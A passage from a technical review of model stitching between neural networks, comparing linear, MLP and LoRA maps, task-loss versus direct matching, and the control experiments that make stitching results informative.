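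The gated design's lead may come partly from normalising its input and starting from a least-squares fit, as well as from its nonlinear branch. Behnam and colleagues argue that a plain MLP has trouble early in training because it must learn the alignment and the nonlinear correction at once, whereas their design fits the alignment first. Comparing the full design with one trained with the branch switched off throughout would show how much the nonlinearity contributes.

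Other choices mattered much more than the type of map. For a stitch from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into the 1-billion one, training directly on the task gave a ROUGE-L of 24 to 28. Aligning the caches first raised it to 65.4, and also training the stitch to copy the larger model's predictions raised it to 65.7. The choice of source layers moved F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) from 53.8 to 63.2. An experiment that used a better training recipe for its nonlinear stitch than for its linear one could easily find a large gain that came from the recipe, not the nonlinearity.

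They also found that some layers of the smaller model's cache had no good linear match in any candidate layer of the larger model, and took this as a sign of nonlinear mismatch. A weak linear match could also mean that the larger model's cache lacks some of the information, which no stitch can restore.

These results provide little evidence about next-token loss on ordinary text. The experiment includes no ROUGE-L score for either model alone on that test, so there is no baseline for measuring how much of the gap was closed.

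### Linear, MLP and LoRA stitches between image models

Mai and colleagues tested three stitches between two large image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which both have 24 layers. The first was a linear layer and the second a two-layer MLP. The third reused a frozen layer of the source model and trained only a LoRA, a low-rank update to its weights. The table gives classification accuracy on satellite images.

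| Cut at layer | DINOv2 → SigLIP2: linear | MLP | LoRA | SigLIP2 → DINOv2: linear | MLP | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.1% | 51.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| 6 | 54.3% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 56.4% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 59.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| 14 | 66.5% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 69.6% | 65.3% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 66.2% |
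| 22 | 69.6% | 71.8% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 72.2% | 65.0% |

The MLP is best in nine of the twelve cases. Its median lead over the linear stitch is 1.7 points, but it leads by 25.6 points when stitching from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2. Elsewhere, the paper reports accuracies of 59.8% and 61.1% for the same MLP at layers 6 and 10 in that direction, compared with 55.8% and 59.3% in this comparison. These discrepancies are as large as many of the differences between stitches, so the smaller differences mean little.

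The MLP's 25.6-point lead over the linear stitch may come from a training failure rather than a limit of linear maps. The linear stitch reached 26.1%, close to the 25.1% that an MLP reached at the same cut when Mai and colleagues trained it on the task from a random start. In the opposite direction, a linear stitch at layer 2 came within 3.5 points of the MLP.

The LoRA stitch did worse than the linear stitch in ten of the twelve cases. Mai and colleagues call this counterintuitive because, of the three stitches, only LoRA can move information between image patches. They suggest that an imperfect match leaves more room for the two models' strengths to combine.

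A simpler explanation is that this stitch can't easily change the coordinate system. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the source's vector passes through in the source's own coordinates. Only the small added part could rotate the whole space, and a low-rank update to a frozen layer is unlikely to make it do so. The stitch can compute nonlinear functions that a linear map can't, but it is much less able to change coordinates.

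A stitch can adapt to the classification task as well as translate between models. An MLP has more capacity to adapt, which favours the nonlinear stitch. Mai and colleagues controlled for this with self-stitched models, but only with the MLP. A linear self-stitch would be the matching baseline for the linear stitch.

### Steering image generators from a language model

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) also compared all three kinds of map, this time for steering vectors. They tested whether a direction learned in a language model could stop an image generator from producing violent or sexual images. They took the average difference between the language model's states on 1,000 safe prompts and on matching unsafe ones, mapped this direction into the space of the generator's text encoder, which processes the prompt, and added it there.

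They fitted a rotation, a ridge regression and a small MLP on 27,000 harmless texts, using the final-layer state averaged over each text. They gave every converted vector the same length, so the maps differ only in the direction of their output. The table uses Llama-3.1-8B as the source and shows the share of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an unsafe image, as judged by two automatic detectors. The number in brackets is FID, which measures how far the images for harmless captions differ from a reference set (lower is better).

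| Image generator | No steering | Generator's own vector | Rotation | Ridge | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% (29.2) | 8.5% (35.3) | 3.8% (34.4) | 11.0% (35.5) | 11.4% (34.4) |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% (34.5) | 9.6% (43.5) | 3.5% (49.1) | 12.4% (42.4) | 12.4% (41.8) |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% (31.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 8.7% (43.1) | 17.1% (33.9) | 18.4% (33.6) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% (31.7) | 9.1% (42.1) | 0.2% (73.5) | 10.5% (42.2) | 12.1% (42.7) |

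The MLP and ridge regression gave almost the same results. Poppi and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B as sources, for twelve combinations in all. The MLP's unsafe rate was lower than ridge's in three, equal in two and higher in seven, and the difference was always under two percentage points.

The rotation had the lowest unsafe rate in all twelve, but it often did more damage to harmless images, and on Z-Image-Turbo the FID more than doubled. Damage alone can lower a generator's unsafe rate, and a random vector cut Z-Image-Turbo's rate from 30.4% to 17.1%. On Flux1-Schnell, though, the rotation matched the MLP's FID with a third of its unsafe rate, so it found the better direction there. As in the steering experiments of Murphy and Brostow, a comparison at one strength partly measures which map steers more strongly.

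The MLP is also at a disadvantage in this kind of test because, unlike an affine map, it converts a steering vector differently depending on the state. Poppi and colleagues passed the steering vector itself through the MLP, as if it were a state. If a one-dimensional map is $T(x)=|x|$ and the steering vector is $+1$, this gives $T(1)=1$. But adding the steering vector to a state at $-2$ changes the map's output from 2 to 1, so the converted vector pushes the wrong way.

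A more faithful method would compute $T(x+\delta)-T(x)$ for a steering vector $\delta$ at many real states $x$, then average the differences or steer each state with its own difference. The MLP's tie with ridge therefore does not rule out that a nonlinear map could improve steering.

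## When does a successful stitch mislead?

A stitched model can have a low loss even when the source and the receiver represent text quite differently. The receiver's later layers turn many different vectors into the same prediction, and task-loss matching gives all of those vectors the same loss.

Suppose the receiver's vector at the cut is $(y_1, y_2)$, and its later layers give the first of two possible next tokens the probability $1/(1+e^{-y_1})$. On ordinary text, the vector is $(2,1)$ before the first token and $(-2,-1)$ before the second, so the receiver's loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.13 nats. A stitch that sends the same contexts to $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$ has a loss of 0.00005 nats, although the receiver never produces either vector. Real text is less predictable, so a stitch gains little from such extreme confidence, but it can still put any value in directions like $y_2$ that don't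 affect the later layers' output.

### Late layers into early ones

The first clear evidence that a successful stitch can mislead came from image classifiers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen small ResNets on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For every ordered pair of networks, they stitched every block of the source into every block of the receiver. A late block of the source could feed almost any earlier block of the receiver with high accuracy, although they had expected each block to fit one or two blocks at a similar depth. Stitches that skipped layers did badly.

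They offered two explanations. The late layers might still hold everything the early ones need, or might need to pass on only the class of the image. Or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic vectors that happen to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared the task-trained stitch's output with that of a stitch fitted by direct matching. The task-trained stitch's output was usually farther from the receiver's own vectors, but not by the orders of magnitude they had expected, and they left the question open.

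### Vectors the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. They fitted every affine stitch by direct matching on 100 images, and for task-loss matching they then trained it further on the classification loss. They also stitched different layers of the same network to each other.

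Within one network, a sensible similarity score should be highest between a layer and itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random initialization, it should be highest between layers at the same depth. The table shows how often each score was highest for the correct layer.

| Score | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
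| Accuracy after task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Distance after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Distance after a rotation | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiver layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations from its activations on unrelated images. They then ran the detectors on the stitched vectors. A score of 0.5 means that a detector cannot distinguish stitched vectors from the receiver's own, and 1 means that it always can.

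After task-loss matching, most detector scores were close to 1, even where the stitched network classified very well. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. In some cases, training pushed the stitch's output outside the normal range even though the stitch joined a layer to itself and started as the identity map. With direct matching, by contrast, the detector flagged vectors as abnormal only when accuracy was low.

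Balogh and Jelasity therefore favour direct matching as a measure of similarity, though they still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence against similarity. Their second set of tests measured whether each score tracks differences in what a linear probe can read from a layer. Across networks with different random starts, stitched accuracy after direct matching tracked these differences better than any other score for ViTs on all three datasets. The rotation distance was inconsistent. On one dataset, it had a rank correlation of 0.93 for ResNets but no significant correlation for ViTs.

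The evidence for direct matching is weaker than the first table suggests. Direct matching passes the same-network check almost automatically, because the identity map has zero error. On the two-network check for ViTs, the architecture closest to a language model, its stitched accuracy was barely above chance. The detectors also respond to any systematic difference, harmful or not. An affine stitch from a narrow model into a wider one reaches only part of the wider space, so a detector could always recognise its output, whatever objective the stitch was fitted with. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and note that they don't know how general the problem is.

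### Why direct matching can be too harsh

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes task-loss matching as too forgiving and direct matching as too penalising. Direct matching ignores which directions the receiver's later layers use. Suppose a receiver's vectors have a variance of 100 along a direction its later layers don't use and 0.01 along the one that decides the prediction. A stitch from a source that contains only the first direction can explain 99.99% of the variance but carry no information about the prediction, while a stitch from a source that contains only the second can predict perfectly and explain just 0.01% of the variance.

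Like outlier dimensions, large variances can distort the fit of a rotation, a ridge regression or an MLP. They can distort the score of an affine map fitted by plain least squares, but not its fit. So if such a map does worse than one fitted by task-loss matching, large variances can't be the reason. For example, when the source's vector doesn't fully determine the receiver's, least squares predicts an average of the possible vectors, which the nonlinear later layers may handle badly.

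Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried an objective between the two, which matches the receiver's activations at the cut and at every later layer except the last. It divides each error by the size of the receiver's activations at that layer.

In one study of image classifiers, no stitching objective was safe on its own. One source model was trained on images in which a single coloured pixel gave away the class, and it did barely better than chance on ordinary images. The researchers stitched it into a normal classifier, using images that contained the pixel. In the deep layers, the stitched model agreed closely with that classifier under every objective, including direct matching.

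Their remedy is to fit the stitch on artificial pictures. For each training picture $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source's vector at the cut is almost the same as for $x$. They then fit the stitch on the resulting picture $x'$, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target. Since the source gives $x$ and $x'$ nearly the same vector, the stitched model must respond to both in nearly the same way. It therefore agrees with the receiver on the real picture $x$ only if the receiver also responds to both alike. With this method, the agreement between the pixel-trained source and the normal classifier fell to chance. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because gradient steps can't adjust discrete tokens as they adjust pixels.

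### Stitching noise into a classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show how little information a source network needs for a stitch to succeed. Using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they trained one network to recognise the digit while the colour varied at random, and another to recognise the colour while the digit varied. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, fitting the stitch on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network on its own.

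To rule out the possibility that information about the digit's shape had leaked through the colour network, they trained a network on pictures of plain colour with no digit and stitched it into a classifier of greyscale digits. The stitched network sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own digits. They then replaced the source network with clusters of vectors, made by picking one random vector for each class and adding noise to it. Stitching these clusters into the receiver worked equally well.

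The same thing happened with larger networks. Clustered noise reached 96.6% accuracy when stitched into an ImageNet classifier before the third block of layers, and 100% from the fourth, while the classifier scores 76.1% on real pictures. An ImageNet network stitched into the last layer of a birdsong classifier sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, although the birdsong classifier scores only 78.0% on birdsong.

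Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeed because the source's vectors form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters mean. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. Noise stitched before the first two blocks of the ImageNet classifier also failed, scoring below 5%.

A stitch between language models is less likely to mislead in this way. An affine map from a space of width 768 can send any 769 points in general position to any targets, which is plenty for ten classes. Ordinary text contains far more distinct contexts, and each needs its own probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens. A low next-token loss on held-out text is therefore stronger evidence than high accuracy on a ten-class task. Tests with only a few possible outcomes, such as multiple-choice questions or checks of a reply's language, are closer to the image experiments, so the autoencoder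 stitch's large gains on science questions call for more caution than a similar improvement in loss would.

### Cuts near either end

The position of the cut also affects how much a low loss means. If the stitch comes after the source's last layer, the receiver contributes only its unembedding, and the stitched model is nearly the source. If the stitch comes before the receiver's first layer, the source contributes almost nothing. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these extreme cases to check its code. It joins the lower layers of a base model to the upper layers of its post-trained version, or the reverse, without a map. As expected, cuts at the very bottom and very top each reproduced one of the two models.

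*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fitted affine maps from one model's final hidden states to another's and generated text through the second model's frozen output head. Some pairs wrote coherent answers, and quality depended strongly on how much the two tokenizers overlapped. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% alone and 68% through the head of Llama-3-8B, which scored 58% alone. Llama scored 48% through Qwen's head. The source model did most of the computation in these stitches, so the results mainly show that the two output heads score tokens in linearly related ways.

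When Gorbett and Jana compared other layers, linear alignment failed almost entirely at all but the last one or two. They conclude that the models share an output space and that the result is not evidence of shared reasoning. Chen et al. and Baek et al. got usable stitches in middle layers, but mostly between models of the same family and with more text to fit the maps.

### What a flexible map can fit

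With a nonlinear stitch of unlimited size, success is guaranteed. Suppose that the source gives every different context a different vector. One can then, in principle, recover the context from the vector and compute what the receiver would have produced for it:

$$T^* = g_{\le m}\circ f_{\le \ell}^{-1}.$$

Like any other stitch, this one can act on one token's vector at a time because that vector depends on all the text before it. It has zero reconstruction error, so the stitched model has exactly the receiver's loss. It would also work if the source were an untrained network.

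The assumption about distinct vectors is realistic. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets it, ignoring rounding. They use it in a theorem about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The experimenter fits an invertible alignment map that rewrites a hidden vector in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable of the algorithm. The experimenter then replaces them with their values from another input, maps the vector back and lets the network finish. The network passes the test if its answers change as the algorithm's would.

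Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm passes on any network that solves the task. They also assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer gives two inputs the same vector, that every layer has some vector for each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Since each input has its own vector, the map can look up which input it has, and since each output has a vector, the inverse map can choose one that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

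They also tested how easy such maps are to learn. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. When the map was an eight-layer invertible network, Pythia models with random weights scored almost perfectly on the test, although they can't do the task. Orthogonal maps scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

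The theorem covers alignment maps, which rewrite one network's vector, so it does not apply directly to stitches, which join two networks. But $T^*$ leads to the same conclusion. The existence of an accurate nonlinear stitch is not evidence about whether two models are similar, so any evidence has to come from how small the stitch is and how little data it needs. Its size can be compared with that of the layers it replaces. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ weights. The one-hidden-layer MLP of Zhou and colleagues has about a sixth as many, and one direction of the autoencoder of Kotama and colleagues has about two-thirds as many. Both act on single tokens and so can't compute attention, but the autoencoder is large enough to do some of a layer's other computation.

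Linear maps have a milder version of the same problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model in which one direction records whether a noun is masculine or feminine and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the noun's gender changes the verb's number, even though the model itself never connects them. They found such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A linear stitch could make a similar mistake if two properties always occur together in the fitting text. It may map the source's direction for one property to the receiver's direction for the other, and only text in which one property occurs without the other would reveal the error.

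Using only linear maps avoids the problem with flexible maps, but someone who does so could never find out whether a network encodes concepts nonlinearly. In support of this restriction, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that some networks do encode concepts nonlinearly.

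### Controls that make a comparison informative

Each control below tests one innocent explanation for a low loss, or for one kind of map beating another.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained source | The stitch and the receiver do the work, and the source's training adds nothing |
| Shuffled pairs | The map matches the overall spread of the vectors, or fits noise |
| Current token only | The source passes on nothing but which token it is reading |
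| Held-out domains | The map has learned quirks of its fitting text |
| Equal tuning effort | One kind of map simply had a better training recipe |
| Loss against map size | The larger map computes what the source has not |

**Untrained source.** Bansal and colleagues tested stitching from an untrained network with image classifiers, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using this baseline to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. For language models, the baseline can be better than expected. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features were about as easy to describe automatically as those of trained models. Most of them responded to one token or a few, so a random network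 preserves the identity of its input tokens.

The method of randomising the source also matters. Heap and colleagues got results closer to the trained model when they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix than when they used the model's actual starting weights. Another option is to keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else. A fair control for a stitch would use the matched weights, since the starting weights may fail only because their scale is wrong.

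**Shuffled pairs.** For direct matching, one can pair each source vector with the receiver's vector for a randomly chosen token, refit the map and score it again. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) built a general correction from this idea in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeat the shuffle many times, treat any score below a high percentile of the shuffled scores as zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1.

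The correction is necessary because unrelated vectors don't give a similarity of zero. If both sets are whitened and independent, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix add up on average to

$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}.$$

For two models of width 768 and 5,000 pairs, this is about 118, though the true value is zero. Gröger and colleagues show that distances based on rotations have the same kind of bias, which grows with the width and shrinks with the number of pairs. Picking the best of many layers adds another bias, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. In a stitching experiment, it is simpler to choose the cut on one set of texts and report the loss on another.

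Task-loss matching has no paired vectors to shuffle, but one can shuffle the source model's vectors among positions in the text before fitting the map. The stitched model can then learn little more than how common each token is. A finer version swaps vectors only between occurrences of the same token, which preserves the token's identity but removes information about its context.

**Current token only.** The simplest version of this control replaces the source with a table of one vector per vocabulary token. Under direct matching, the best vector for a token is the average of the receiver's vectors at the cut over all occurrences of that token. The stitched model would still do better than a model that predicts from the last token alone, because the receiver's later layers can attend to earlier positions and rebuild some of the context. An earlier cut leaves more layers to do this, so a good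 stitch there is weaker evidence about the source.

Call the loss with the table $L_{\text{token}}$. The share of the receiver's contextual advantage that a stitch delivers is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{token}}-L_{\text{stitch}}}{L_{\text{token}}-L_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

The affine stitch from GPT-2 Small to Medium has a loss of 3.08 nats, compared with 2.77 for Medium itself. The stitch would recover 82% of Medium's advantage over the table if the table's loss were 4.5 nats, but only 42% if it were 3.3. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that token identity accounts for much of what a residual vector contains, but they did not stitch models, so the actual share for this pair is unknown.

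**Held-out domains.** In their experiments on names, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also fitted their maps on one set of names and tested them on another. The accuracy of their nonlinear map then fell sharply, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. A stitch needs the same kind of test, such as fitting on web text and scoring on code or another language. A fair comparison requires refitting either every kind of map on the new text or none of them. In the comparison on Wikipedia text, only the affine map was refitted.

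**Equal tuning effort.** Smith and colleagues note that when a stitch fails, either no good map exists or training didn't find one. They trained their larger stitches for 20 passes over the data at one learning rate, without tuning, and they suspect that longer training would have rescued some failures. A fair comparison gives each kind of map the same target, the same tokens and the same number of trial settings. The gated design, which starts from the fitted affine map, also removes most of the risk that a nonlinear stitch loses only because its training stopped early.

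**Loss against map size.** Sutter, Minder and colleagues tracked Pythia-410M through training with maps of several sizes. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the first training step, while maps of one or two layers did so only later, so only the small maps revealed a difference between the trained and untrained model. A similar test for stitches would plot next-token loss against the number of map parameters, with one curve for the trained source and one for the untrained source. If a larger MLP lowers both curves by similar amounts, the improvement probably comes from the MLP's own computation. If it lowers only the trained curve, the trained source probably contains something that the smaller maps could not extract.

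No rule determines where on such a curve to stop. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recount that researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

### When a rotation fails for the wrong reason

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models have different geometries because a plain rotation fits badly. If the receiver's centred vectors are a rotated copy of the source's, but $c$ times as long, a rotation without a scale leaves

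$$\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^2$$

of the variance unexplained. For $c=100$ this is 98%, so the rotation seems to explain 2% of the variance when the two shapes are identical. In the other direction, $c=0.01$ and the explained variance is about −9,800.

A wrong scale damages the stitched model as well as the score. In a model with RMSNorm, each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so the first layer after the stitch reads a vector correctly even if its length is wrong. But the layers then add outputs of their usual size. If the stream is 100 times too long, these additions hardly change its direction, and the later layers have almost no effect. If it is 100 times too short, the first few additions outweigh it. Fitting a single scale factor fixes both problems.

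Outlier dimensions are harder to correct because no single scale suits both them and the ordinary dimensions. Fitting a series of maps on the same tokens can reveal the cause of a poor fit: a plain rotation, a rotation with one scale, a rotation between standardised vectors, whiten-rotate-recolour and finally a free affine map. A large gain from standardising suggests that a few coordinates have unusual variances. If only the free map does well, then probably the models arrange their features differently or one lacks some of the other's features.

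Two models can also have the same nearest neighbours for each input but place them at different distances. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, most of the reported convergence between large models on overall measures of similarity disappeared. The models still matched on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. A rotation would fit such a pair of models badly even with the right scale and no outliers.
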